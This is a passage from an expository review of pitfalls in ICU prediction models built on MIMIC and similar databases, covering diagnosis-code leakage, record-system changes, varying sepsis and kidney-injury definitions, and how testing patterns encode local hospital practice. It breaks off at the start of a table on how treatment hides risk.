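Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how well diagnosis codes alone predict death in hospital. They took 422,534 admissions from version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV, of which 2.0% ended in death, and trained three types of model on the codes, without vital signs, blood tests or drugs. On held-out patients the AUROC was between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than that of published models that had access to the rest of the record.

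The most influential codes explain this result. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. The other two models relied heavily on a code for a do-not-resuscitate order, and one also used a code for a superficial injury to the cornea, which has no obvious connection to death. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable.

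Suppose the model would give a patient a 1% risk of death without the palliative care code. Her odds are 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. The code multiplies the odds by 98, to about 0.99, which is a risk of about 50%. The stored record includes the code, so the model ranks her correctly among the patients likely to die. On her first day in hospital, nobody has assigned the code yet, so the model gives her a 1% risk.

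External validation can miss this error. Another hospital's stored records also contain codes assigned after discharge, so a model that relies on them can score well there too. The failure appears only when somebody runs the model on patients still in the hospital.

Ramadan and colleagues searched Google Scholar in November 2024, ranked the results by citations per year, and took the top 50 prediction studies on each of MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Of these, 92 predicted an event in the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnosis codes as features, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. The count does not show how much each of the 37 results depends on the leak. A code for diabetes reveals far less than one for brain death, and doctors usually know about a patient's diabetes on the first day. The count also leaves out studies on private hospital data, where Ramadan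 and colleagues suspect the problem is at least as common but cannot check.

It is often hard to tell whether a study has this problem. Zhou and Zhang intend their heart surgery model for use early in an admission, and nine of its features are illnesses identified from ICD codes, but they do not say whether the codes come from the same admission. Most of the nine, such as high blood pressure and obesity, are long-standing conditions that a surgeon would know about. But one is cerebrovascular disease, which includes strokes, and a stroke can be a complication of the surgery. If the codes come from the same admission, that feature may partly reflect strokes that happened after the prediction.

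The flag for conditions present on admission doesn't show which diagnoses staff knew about at that point, because coders add it after they have chosen the codes. They would flag a tumour that doctors found on the fifth day, though nobody could have recorded it on the first. Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction in advance and using only data recorded by then. For diagnosis codes this may mean using only those from earlier admissions, which leaves none for patients new to the hospital. MIMIC has no timestamps for these codes, so its users cannot tell which diagnoses staff knew about early in a stay.

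### When a hospital changes its software

In 2008 the ICUs at Beth Israel Deaconess replaced their bedside system, CareVue, with MetaVision. Every bedside measurement got a new item number. Heart rate, for example, went from 211 to 220045. MIMIC-III covers both systems, so researchers can use it to test how a change of software affects a model within one hospital.

De-identification hides the real years from most users, but Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained them under a special agreement for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019). They used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 first ICU stays of at least 36 hours to predict death in the ICU. For each year from 2003 to 2012, they trained a model on all earlier years and tested it on that year, as if the hospital retrained its model annually.

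They prepared the data in several ways. In the raw version, each of 181 item numbers was a separate feature. In the grouped version, clinical experts sorted the items into 68 concepts, so heart rate from either system became one feature, and blood sugar from a finger prick or laboratory sample became another. The table shows the average AUROC over all test years and the largest fall from the first test year to a later one. LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks for data that arrive over time.

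| Model | Average AUROC, raw | Average AUROC, grouped | Largest fall, raw | Largest fall, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The raw models failed because they had learned weights for items such as 211 (heart rate), which were empty after the switch. Heart rates were now recorded under 220045, which had no values in the older records, so training could not have found a useful weight for it. Retraining each year helped only slowly. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of MetaVision data, and most of the other models did not recover quickly.

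Models are usually tested on MIMIC-III by splitting the patients at random, which hides much of this decline. When Nestor and colleagues did this, the random forest on raw data had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with an average of 0.76 when they tested it on future years. For the grouped data, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

The result helps in judging how well a model will transfer, because moving it to a hospital with different software changes its inputs in a similar way. The hospital stayed the same, and its patients and treatments probably changed little in a single year, so the change in recording must account for most of the fall. The fall of 0.29 is a worst case, since anyone installing a model would probably notice that the heart rate column was blank. The fall of 0.06 is a better guide to the loss that remains after careful matching. The loss would probably be larger at a different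 hospital, where patients and treatments also differ.

Nestor and colleagues also tried grouping items automatically, by matching item names to a medical dictionary, to avoid the manual work. This helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but did not restore the other two models' performance. Their expert grouping applies only to MIMIC, and they say clinicians would have to make a new one for any other record system.

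MIMIC-IV's users cannot repeat this test because all of its bedside data come from MetaVision. The hospital changed its software again on 1 June 2024, when it introduced an electronic health record from the company Epic, according to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Patient Portal*. The old hospital-wide system was custom-made, as Johnson and colleagues note, whereas Epic is a commercial product that many hospitals use.

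Terrance Lee, a senior medical information officer at the hospital's parent organisation, described the move in Healthcare Innovation's *Two Boston Hospital CMIOs Report on Their Epic Go-Lives* (2025). To convert five years of data, staff had to map it to the new system and then check it. They copied some of the rest by hand. After the switch they were still working to stabilise how doctors order laboratory tests and to send results to the right people. Lee does not say whether the ICUs kept MetaVision, and the hospital's announcement does not cover this either.

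MIMIC-IV ends in 2022, before Beth Israel Deaconess switched its hospital-wide records to Epic. To run a model trained on MIMIC-IV there today, a team would have to match the model's features to Epic's entries and test it again, much as another hospital would.

### What shared formats can fix

Several shared formats and tools are meant to make this matching easier. OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) is a common database layout with a standard number for each clinical concept. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard that record systems use to exchange data. MEDS (Medical Event Data Standard) stores a patient's record as a list of events, each with a time, a code and sometimes a value. The ricu package, for the programming language R, has ready-made definitions of concepts such as heart rate for several public ICU databases.

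Formats like these can solve the problem that broke the raw models in 2008. Once somebody has matched items 211 and 220045 to the same concept and converted the units, the same program can run on both. People still do the matching and can get it wrong. MIMIC-IV once included codes from LOINC, a standard list of laboratory tests, but Johnson and colleagues removed them in version 2.0 after users reported errors, and moved the matching work to the public code repository.

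Mapping databases to a common structure cannot add details that the source lacks, and it sometimes discards details that the source has. The documentation of reprodICU, a project that maps public ICU databases this way, gives examples of both. The eICU database records procedures only as free text, and matching them all to ICD codes by hand was too large a task, according to reprodICU's *WHAT is WHERE*. The project also merges temperatures from every part of the body into one series, although armpit readings are usually lower than those taken deep inside the body.

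A conversion can even create a time that nobody recorded. In MIMIC-IV the diagnoses belong to the whole hospital stay, but reprodICU's *WIP OMOP CDM v5 4 FORMAT* explains that the project dates them to the end of each ICU stay within it. Suppose the woman with pneumonia leaves the ICU on day 3 and has a cardiac arrest on the ward on day 6. The converted data would show a diagnosis of cardiac arrest on day 3. A researcher who trusted that date could build a model that appears to predict the arrest but relies on a diagnosis made after it.

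A common data format such as OMOP cannot standardise decisions about whether to make an entry. When Guo and colleagues compared the two children's hospitals, Stanford's data were already in OMOP and Toronto's were not. Converting Toronto's records would give its code for high potassium the same concept number as Stanford's, but the code would still appear in only 38 admissions.

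## How much depends on how the outcome is defined?

A model's label comes from the same kinds of records as its features. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and no single test can establish that a patient has it or when it began. Researchers therefore compute the label afterwards from drug charts, laboratory requests and vital signs, making choices at every step. Two teams using the same MIMIC-IV patients can both report that they predicted sepsis when they have predicted different events.

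### The Sepsis-3 recipe

Most recent studies say they use Sepsis-3, the definition that an international task force published in 2016. Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, worked out how to apply it to stored records, using 1.3 million hospital visits in Pennsylvania. The recipe has four steps:

1. Look for an antibiotic and a culture, which is a sample of blood, urine or another fluid that the laboratory checks for bacteria. If the antibiotic came first, staff must have taken the sample within 24 hours. If the sample came first, a doctor must have ordered the antibiotic within 72 hours.
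2. Date the suspected infection to the earlier of the two events.
3. Take the period from 48 hours before that time to 24 hours after it.
4. Check whether the patient's SOFA score for organ failure rose by at least 2 points in that period.

The first two steps depend on what doctors did. The recipe therefore misses patients whose infection nobody suspected, and it can count patients as having sepsis when doctors tested and treated them as a precaution. Seymour and colleagues found bacteria in the blood in only 5% of visits with suspected infection.

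The recipe also leaves open what baseline the score must rise from and when sepsis began. As Gadrey (2020) explains, the score adds up long-standing and new organ failure, but only the new part should count. The task force suggested a baseline of 0 for patients with no known earlier organ trouble, but it gave no method for finding the baseline in old records. Seymour and colleagues dated the infection, which was enough to find infected patients at high risk of death, but an early-warning model needs the hour when the sepsis itself began.

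### One patient, four onset times

Suppose a 64-year-old man is in the ICU after a car crash. His SOFA score is 3 when he arrives and 2 from hour 12. It rises to 4 at hour 30, when his blood pressure drops, and to 5 at hour 40. A nurse draws blood for a culture at hour 36 and gives the first antibiotic at hour 38, so the suspected infection dates from hour 36.

Rockenschaub and colleagues compared each score with the lowest one in the previous 24 hours. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, compared each score with the patient's first, and also tried using the time of suspected infection as the time of sepsis onset.

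| Rule for the onset of sepsis | Onset |
|---|---|
| Score 2 points above the lowest of the past 24 hours (Rockenschaub and colleagues) | hour 30 |
| Time of suspected infection (Cohen and colleagues) | hour 36 |
| Score 2 points above the first score (Cohen and colleagues) | hour 40 |
| Score 2 points above an assumed baseline of 0 | hour 0 |

Under the last rule the man already has sepsis when he arrives. Both teams would then leave him out, because they exclude patients whose sepsis begins in the first few hours.

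The definition can also determine whether he counts as having sepsis at all. Suppose the culture shows no bacteria and his doctors stop the antibiotic after two days. Rockenschaub and colleagues would not count him, because they require at least three days of treatment to exclude antibiotics that doctors give as a precaution. Cohen and colleagues would, because they require only two doses within 96 hours.

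These differences determine whether an alarm counts as correct. If a model has to warn of sepsis no more than six hours before onset, an alarm at hour 28 is correct when onset is at hour 30 and false when it is at hour 36.

### Kidney injury

Acute kidney injury has a more exact definition, from an international guideline group called KDIGO, but it can be met in two ways. One is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline. The other is urine output below 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight per hour for at least six hours.

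For a patient who weighs 80 kg, the urine limit is 40 ml an hour. If he passes 39 ml an hour from noon on Monday, his kidney injury begins at 18:00 that day under the urine rule. If his creatinine is 0.9 mg/dL at 6:00 on Monday, 1.0 at the same time on Tuesday and 1.3 on Wednesday, the injury begins at 6:00 on Wednesday under the creatinine rule, 36 hours later. If nobody recorded his weight, Rockenschaub and colleagues would assume 75 kg, which would lower the limit to 37.5 ml an hour, and his urine output would look normal.

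The baseline also matters. Rockenschaub and colleagues use the lowest creatinine of the past seven days. If a patient's kidneys failed at home, the first hospital measurement may already be high, and the injury can go unnoticed because the baseline already reflects it.

### Why the rates differ between databases

Rockenschaub and colleagues applied one set of definitions to four public databases, as far as the data allowed. The table shows the share of eligible stays in which each condition began more than six hours after the patient reached the ICU.

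| | MIMIC-IV | eICU | AmsterdamUMCdb | HiRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5.6% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 6.6% |
| Acute kidney injury | 41.7% | 37.9% | 18.6% | 23.2% |
| Evidence of infection | antibiotics and cultures | antibiotics only | antibiotics and cultures | antibiotics only |

Amsterdam has the sickest patients of the four but the lowest rate of both conditions. This may be partly because patients whose organs have already failed on arrival cannot count as new cases. The typical stay was also about twice as long in the two American databases, which left more time for a condition to begin and for staff to record it.

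Missing data also affect the rates. HiRID has no culture data and eICU's are unreliable, so Rockenschaub and colleagues had to accept antibiotics alone as evidence of infection. In 80 of the 208 eICU hospitals, no patients met the sepsis definition. Those hospitals surely treated patients with sepsis, so the likely cause is incomplete data. The team dropped them from the sepsis analysis; keeping them would have lowered the eICU rate.

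For kidney injury, HiRID stores an hourly urine rate, but the other databases store volumes. The team divided each volume by the hours since the previous entry, but divided a patient's first volume by one hour. If a nurse first emptied the bag after six hours, the patient's calculated urine rate would be six times its true value.

How often a hospital runs tests can also change its recorded sepsis rate. Clinical risk scores usually count a missing measurement as normal, as Seymour and colleagues note. A hospital that rarely tests for bilirubin, which SOFA uses to score the liver, will therefore record less liver failure, and so less sepsis, than one that tests everybody.

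A single detail of the definition can change the measured sepsis rate more than the choice of hospital does. An earlier study that did not require three days of antibiotics found sepsis in as many as 37% of HiRID stays. Rockenschaub and colleagues, who did require them, found it in 6.6% and suspect that the three-day rule explains the gap. Across their four databases, the rate varied only between 4.2% and 6.6%, and they conclude that this remaining variation may come from real differences between patients, from data quality or from both.

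### How far the AUROC moves

Cohen and colleagues measured how much the onset rule affects a model's results. Using MIMIC-III patients from the MetaVision years, they trained three types of model to predict sepsis six hours ahead: gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), an LSTM neural network, and a Cox model (a standard method for predicting the time to an event). Depending on the definition, they found between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis.

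| Onset of sepsis | Gradient boosting | LSTM | Cox model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in SOFA score | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Suspected infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Whichever came first | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

Gradient boosting had the highest AUROC under every definition, by 0.013 to 0.049. But the Cox model scored higher when onset was set at suspected infection (0.844) than gradient boosting did when onset was set at whichever event came first (0.829). If these two results had appeared in separate papers, a reader would probably have concluded that the Cox model was better.

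Much of this difference came from which patients each definition excluded. Cohen and colleagues dropped everyone whose sepsis began within four hours of arrival, and the earliest-event rule put more patients in that group. When they dropped the same patients under all three definitions, the LSTM's advantage from using suspected infection instead of the earliest event shrank from 0.063 to 0.012, and gradient boosting's shrank from 0.040 to 0.022. Patients who developed sepsis soon after arrival were apparently easier to predict.

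Some choices mattered less. Changing the period in which the SOFA score had to rise altered the size of the cohort considerably but hardly changed the models' performance. Accepting cultures of fluids other than blood lowered the AUROC of every model under every definition, by 0.013 to 0.037.

These differences all occur among studies that use Sepsis-3, and many teams depart from it further. Oliveira, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction*, accepted either an antibiotic or a positive culture as evidence of infection, while the original definition requires both an antibiotic and a culture. Their MIMIC-IV cohort has 35,215 ICU admissions, more than a third of all ICU stays in the database, and only 66.3% of these patients received antibiotics. Rockenschaub and colleagues found 3,730 cases in an older version of MIMIC-IV, though they counted only sepsis that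 began after the first six hours.

Other teams use billing codes. *Using machine learning methods to predict in-hospital mortality of sepsis patients* describes its MIMIC-III patients as meeting Sepsis-3, but the researchers identified infections from diagnosis codes. Among 11,791 ICU admissions to the Boston hospital between 2008 and 2012, 49.1% met the Sepsis-3 criteria on admission, while only 9.0% had an explicit code for sepsis. The coded patients were much sicker, and 30.1% of them died in hospital, compared with 14.5% of those who met the Sepsis-3 criteria. A model that predicts death in "sepsis patients" therefore applies to a different group of people depending on how its developers identified them.

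The clearest evidence that the label alone can change a model's results comes from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues trained a sepsis model from the company Epic on patients at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, using the Sepsis-3 label. They then ran it during 198,494 visits to the system's hospitals without showing staff its scores, and checked the same scores against three definitions of sepsis.

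| Definition | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, for US quality reporting | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The AUROC varied by 0.09 between definitions, although the model, patients and hospitals were the same. It was highest for SEP-1, even though the model was trained on a different definition. But at every alarm threshold, the share of flagged patients who had the condition was highest for Sepsis-3, so the AUROC alone does not show which definition suits the model best.

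If the development team identified sepsis from antibiotics and cultures but the target hospital uses billing codes, a fall in AUROC at the target hospital may come from the model, the label or both. *Body temperature as a dynamic host-response biomarker in sepsis* combines data from MIMIC-IV, eICU and a hospital in Nanjing, and identifies sepsis separately in each source according to the available data. Cohen and colleagues recommend that every study publish the full procedure for extracting its label, normally with the code. A target hospital could then apply the same rule if it had recorded the necessary data.

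### Problems with death as an outcome

Death is the most consistently defined of the common outcomes. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* notes that rates of death in hospital vary between cohorts, but the definition usually does not. Researchers still have to choose where and until when to count deaths, and they have to guess some details. MIMIC-IV marks deaths in hospital but not deaths in the ICU, so Rockenschaub and colleagues counted a death as an ICU death if the patient's last ward was an ICU. For HiRID, they used the time of the last heart rate or blood pressure reading as the time of death.

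The period over which deaths are counted makes a large difference. In Oliveira and colleagues' cohort, 14.5% of patients died in hospital and 25.5% died within 90 days, so about 3,900 of the 35,215 admissions count as survivals under the in-hospital label but as deaths under the 90-day label.

Hospital death rates leave out patients who are discharged to a hospice and die there. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 ICU patients, of whom 120 will die within a month regardless of treatment. One hospital keeps all 120 until they die, so its death rate is 12%. The other sends 40 of them, mostly patients with advanced cancer, to a hospice, so its rate is 8%. A model trained on the second hospital's records would underestimate the risk that patients with advanced cancer will die within a month. Recalibrating the model to the average death rate would not fix this, because the missing deaths are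 concentrated in one kind of patient. Researchers can instead count a discharge to hospice as a death, or count all deaths within 30 days if they have the dates.

Decisions to limit treatment are harder to deal with. Some ICU patients die after doctors and relatives agree to stop the ventilator, a decision that depends on local custom, the family and the doctors' own forecast. In the stroke study by Cummins and colleagues, the most important features were scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how well a patient responds to speech and touch. The team suggests that predictions could inform decisions such as withdrawing maximum treatment. If doctors in Boston already tended to withdraw treatment from patients with low scores, some of the deaths in the data followed from those decisions, and a model cannot distinguish them from deaths that no treatment would have prevented. A hospital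 that used the model's predictions to decide when to stop treatment would then partly be copying Boston's earlier decisions, and the resulting deaths would seem to confirm the predictions.

To find deaths outside the hospital, Johnson and colleagues matched patients to state death records by name, date of birth and social security number. A patient who died in another state, or whose details did not match, may therefore be counted as a survivor.

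The one-year limit on recorded deaths runs from the patient's last discharge, not from the ICU stay being studied. Suppose two patients leave the ICU and go home in January 2150, and one of them returns to hospital and goes home again in June 2151. If both die in December 2151, the data will include only the death of the patient who returned. A study of two-year survival would therefore count second-year deaths only among people who came back, and would make readmission look far more dangerous than it is. Outcomes at 28 or 90 days avoid this problem, but a target hospital can check predictions of these outcomes only if it can find out who died after going home.

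## Does the model learn about the patient or about the hospital?

When researchers use antibiotics and cultures to decide who had sepsis, the label depends partly on what doctors suspected. Most features depend on doctors too, because a blood test appears in the record only if somebody ordered it. A model trained on such records learns about both patients' conditions and how one hospital's staff respond to them, and ordinary training doesn't separate the two. A weight that reflects how failing kidneys affect survival will probably hold in another hospital, but one that reflects when Boston's doctors order a lactate test may not.

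### How local practice becomes a signal

Statisticians call a measurement's presence informative when knowing that it was taken helps predict the outcome, whatever the result. Its timing and frequency can be informative too. One reason is that doctors order tests when they are worried about a patient. For example, a doctor who thinks a woman with pneumonia looks worse orders another lactate test, and the order enters the record before the result. The doctor may have noticed grey skin or a confused answer that was never recorded as a number, so the order can contain information that no other feature does.

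A model can also learn about the hospital from its care pathways, the standard plans for treating each condition, which often include a set of tests. Suppose one hospital's sepsis pathway requires the emergency nurse to order lactate, bilirubin and a blood culture together for anyone with a fever and a fast pulse. A model trained there can learn that these three orders, made in the same minute, mark a patient whom a nurse suspected of having sepsis. The pattern would not identify such patients at a hospital that orders all three tests for everyone, and it would stop identifying them at the first hospital as soon as managers changed the pathway, even if the patients stayed the same.

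A missing value usually means that nobody ordered the test, which tends to be a good sign, except in the eICU units that had no laboratory interface. Filling in missing values doesn't remove this signal. If a program enters a lactate of 1.2 for every untested patient, thousands of patients have exactly that value, and a flexible model can learn that they do well. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses a neural network to estimate the missing blood results, and reports that the prediction model still had partial access to the pattern of which tests had been done.

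Hospitals test sick people more, so researchers who keep only patients with complete data tend to select sicker ones. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics, grouped by the five-point scale anaesthetists use to rate health. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with drug orders. The effect is also large in MIMIC-IV. *COMBIO* (2026) proposes a risk score based on routine blood tests, and its main mortality comparison required albumin and several other results. Of the 28,988 test admissions with all of these results, 6.5% ended in death, compared with 2.4% of the 434,542 admissions the study started with.

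### The blood count at 4 am

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the timing of a laboratory test and its result predict survival. They included all 669,452 patients aged 89 or under who visited either of two large Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's, in the year from July 2005. For each of 272 tests, they picked one of a patient's results at random and checked whether the patient was alive three years after that year ended.

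Their main example is the white blood cell count, which can rise with infection and fall with some cancer treatments.

| White blood cell count | Alive three years later |
|---|---|
| Normal, ordered at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low, ordered at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high, ordered at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low, at least a year after the previous count | 97.4% |
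| Abnormally high, at least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |

Doctors seldom order a blood count in the middle of the night, or a second one within a day, unless they think the patient is ill. Patients with a normal result at 4 am therefore did worse than patients with an abnormal one in the afternoon. Having a white cell count on file, whatever the result, was associated with 1.45 times the odds of death, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a test had been ordered was linked to survival. For 22 of them, including cholesterol tests, patients with an order lived longer, because doctors order these tests at routine check-ups.

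Agniel and colleagues then compared models that used a test's result with models that used its hour, its weekday and the time since the previous test. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on age, sex and race alone, and timing did better than the result for 118 of these tests (68%). Much of this advantage came from the gap between tests. For patients' single tests, where no gap was available, the result or its high/low flag was the best individual predictor for 126 tests and the hour or weekday was the best for 118.

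These figures probably overstate what timing would add to an ICU model. The study included people who came only for a clinic appointment, so the hour of a test partly separates inpatients from outpatients. Whether the patient was in hospital explained some, but not all, of the link between hour and survival. Everyone in an ICU is an inpatient. If the unit draws everybody's blood at 4 am before the morning round, the timing of that test reveals nothing about a patient, but the timing of an extra test at 2 pm might. The models were also deliberately crude, each using one type of test. Agniel and colleagues say that a proper survival model of this kind might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, because other hospitals work differently.

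### Testing observation patterns in other hospitals

Agniel and colleagues did not try their models anywhere else. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested whether what a model learns from observation patterns survives a move to other hospitals. The task was to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an ICU stay. Pike built five feature sets, each containing everything in the one before:

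1. a minimal baseline of 10 features, with fixed facts about the patient and the latest values of six measurements;
2. the patient's latest state in more detail (42 features);
3. trajectories, which summarise how severe, changeable and rising or falling the measurements were over the 48 hours (326 features);
4. observation patterns, which describe how often and when staff took the measurements (510 features);
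5. a wider range of summaries of both kinds (915 features).

For the woman with pneumonia, the latest state might include a heart rate of 110. The trajectories would show that it was 90 the day before, and the observation patterns would show that nurses charted it 70 times, mostly in the past 12 hours.

The main training data were 7,762 patients from the MetaVision years of MIMIC-III. Pike then ran the models unchanged on 21,682 MIMIC-IV patients who stayed at the same hospital in 2013 or later, and on 43,878 eICU patients from 204 hospitals. Between 12% and 14% of patients died in each group.

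Pike's main measure was log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. If a model gives a patient a 20% risk of death, the penalty is −ln(0.2) = 1.61 if the patient dies and −ln(0.8) = 0.22 if the patient survives. The log loss is the average penalty over all patients, so lower is better. A model that gave every eICU patient the average risk of 12.3% would have a log loss of 0.373.

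| Features | AUROC, MIMIC-IV | AUROC, eICU | Log loss, MIMIC-IV | Log loss, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest state | 0.849 | 0.790 | 0.298 | 0.309 |
| With trajectories | 0.870 | 0.819 | 0.284 | 0.294 |
| With observation patterns as well | 0.876 | 0.818 | 0.279 | 0.295 |

Trajectories improved prediction in both places. In eICU, they lowered the log loss at 91% of the 79 hospitals that had at least 100 patients, 20 deaths and 20 survivors. When Pike retrained the models on 30 resampled versions of the Boston training data, trajectories improved prediction in eICU every time.

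Observation patterns improved prediction only within the Boston hospital. In eICU they raised the log loss by 0.001 (confidence interval −0.001 to 0.004), so there was no clear gain or loss. The patterns helped in 11 of the 30 retrained versions. When Pike gave each hospital equal weight, the log loss rose by 0.003 and the interval excluded zero, so at a typical eICU hospital the patterns made predictions slightly worse.

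Even without observation patterns, the model would have performed worse in eICU than in Boston. The AUROC was 0.059 lower in eICU with the latest state alone and 0.051 lower with trajectories added. Adding trajectories still helped in eICU. The remaining gap must have other causes, such as case mix, treatment or differences in recording. Part of it may come from data on ventilation, which Pike left out of the eICU comparison because the two databases' definitions of a ventilation episode are not comparable.

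### Training on many hospitals

Pike also trained models on eICU and tested them on patients in Boston and at eICU hospitals held back from training. The table shows how adding observation patterns to the trajectories changed the log loss. A negative number is an improvement.

| Training data | Test data | Change in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2008 to 2012 | Boston, 2013 onwards | −0.0056 |
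| Boston, 2008 to 2012 | eICU | +0.0011 |
| eICU | Other eICU hospitals | −0.0040 |
| eICU | Boston, 2008 to 2012 | −0.0054 |
| eICU | Boston, 2013 onwards | −0.0038 |
| 7,762 eICU patients | Boston, 2008 to 2012 | −0.0084 |
| 7,762 eICU patients | Boston, 2013 onwards | −0.0020 |

Observation patterns that a model learned from many hospitals therefore helped at new hospitals, even when Pike cut the eICU training data to the size of the Boston cohort. Nearly quadrupling the Boston training data by adding later Boston patients produced no clear gain in eICU. Pike's explanation is that the variety of measurement routines matters more than the number of patients. A model trained at one hospital cannot distinguish a pattern that marks sick patients everywhere from one that reflects a single unit's habits. Across 200 hospitals, those habits vary, which makes the shared pattern easier to detect.

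The explanation is plausible, but this design cannot prove it. The two databases differ in patients, treatment and definitions as well as in the number of hospitals, and Pike added the reverse tests after seeing the main results. The two gains from the smaller eICU sample, 0.0084 and 0.0020, also differ widely for the same Boston hospital. All the patients were still in intensive care after 48 hours, so the results do not cover earlier predictions. Trajectories also reflect how often patients are measured as well as their physiology, because the highest of 48 heart rate readings will usually be higher than the highest of 12 from the same patient.

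As Pike describes them, two other studies from 2026 support the caution about observation patterns. Yamamoto, Wu and colleagues found that observation-process features made sepsis models transfer less well (*Observation-process features are associated with larger domain shift in sepsis mortality prediction*, medRxiv). They used MIMIC-IV and eICU, so their result is not independent of Pike's. Zou, Wang and colleagues found that the features added little to trajectories for predicting acute kidney injury (*From predictive signal to deployable value*, International Journal of Medical Informatics).

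Simpler models may transfer better between hospitals because they have less room to pick up local habits. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026), which used data from MIMIC-IV and Dresden's university hospital, found that models of low and medium complexity transferred much better than complex ones. But in Pike's study, logistic regression, the simplest type of model, got worse as the feature sets grew. Even a simple formula can pick up many local habits when it has 500 inputs.

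### Should models use observation patterns at all?

Agniel and colleagues argue against treating these patterns as noise. A test ordered at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience and examination of the patient, which the record seldom captures any other way. On this view, a hospital should keep the features, monitor measurement habits, and retrain the model when they change.

Pike tested this by deleting measurements. In models built and tested within eICU, adding observation patterns lowered log loss by 0.0040 when records were complete, but by only 0.0007 when half of the measurements were missing. It raised log loss by 0.0050 when three quarters were missing, and by 0.0180 when the final 12 hours were missing. After retraining on records with the same share of measurements missing, adding the patterns again lowered log loss, by 0.0038 with half of the measurements left and 0.0041 with a quarter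 left. The patterns were therefore still informative, but the old weights no longer fit them.

These numbers allow a rough calculation. If a share q of patients arrive at the prediction with the last 12 hours missing, and the rest have complete records, the observation patterns pay off on average as long as

0.0040 · (1 − q) > 0.0180 · q

which holds while q is below about 18%. A hospital with rare outages would therefore still gain overall from keeping the features, though the harm would fall on a whole unit at once. The calculation looks quite different for a hospital that imports the model and has a different routine, since there the mismatch affects every patient from the first day.

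A hospital that tracks only the number of measurements per patient can also miss changes that affect a model's performance. Pike kept about a quarter of each eICU patient's measurements, either at random or spread across the 48 hours, and ran the Boston models on both versions. The total was the same, but spreading the measurements out lowered the log loss by 0.043 for the model with observation patterns. The difference was 0.007 for the model with trajectories only. These deletions were artificial, since real staff measure less when patients are well and rarely drop three quarters of their readings.

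Retraining has drawbacks as well. The version that Pike retrained on a quarter of the measurements was worse by 0.0175 on complete records, so a hospital has to know how complete its own records are. Retraining also requires enough outcomes. An ICU with 500 long-stay patients a year and 12% mortality records 60 deaths a year, so it would need almost 17 years to match the 1,005 deaths in Pike's Boston training data. Recalibration needs far less data, but in Pike's tests it only partly made up for missing measurements. When the final 12 hours of data were missing, the model with observation patterns was still worse after recalibration than the one without them.

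Using the model can change the testing patterns it relies on. If a high score prompts a doctor to order a lactate test, the order then raises the next score, although the patient is no worse. A low score might reassure staff enough to test less often, which would lower the score again. A model that depends heavily on doctors' concern is also least useful for the patients who most need it, those whose decline nobody has noticed, because they will have few tests on file.

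A middle course is to train the model with features for which tests doctors ordered, then hold those features constant when the model is used. With a feature for "lactate tested", training can attribute the risk associated with doctors' concern to that feature and leave the weight on the lactate value closer to its physiological meaning. The target hospital then sets "lactate tested" to the same value for every patient. This loses the information in the decision to order the test, but it avoids errors that arise when the hospital's testing routine differs from the one in the training data.

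On this evidence, it is reasonable to keep observation patterns in a model trained on many hospitals, or in one that a hospital builds and maintains on its own data. The case is weak for a model trained on MIMIC-IV and used elsewhere, because the possible gain is small and the training data contain only the Boston hospital's routine.

### How treatment hides risk

A model with no observation features at all still learns about the hospital, because its label is what happened to patients under that hospital's care. Let r be a patient's record and a the treatment that follows. Then

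P(death | r) = Σₐ P(a | r) · P(death | r, a)

where P(a | r) is the chance that staff give treatment a to a patient with that record. Two hospitals can have identical patients and equally effective treatments, and still differ in this term.

Take patients who arrive with a potassium level high enough to stop the heart. Suppose 30% of them die if treatment is late and 8% if it begins within the hour. Hospital A treats all of them within the hour. Hospital B has fewer staff at night and manages it for half. Each has 1,000 ICU patients, and the death rate among those with normal potassium is 10% at both. (The figures are invented.)

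| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
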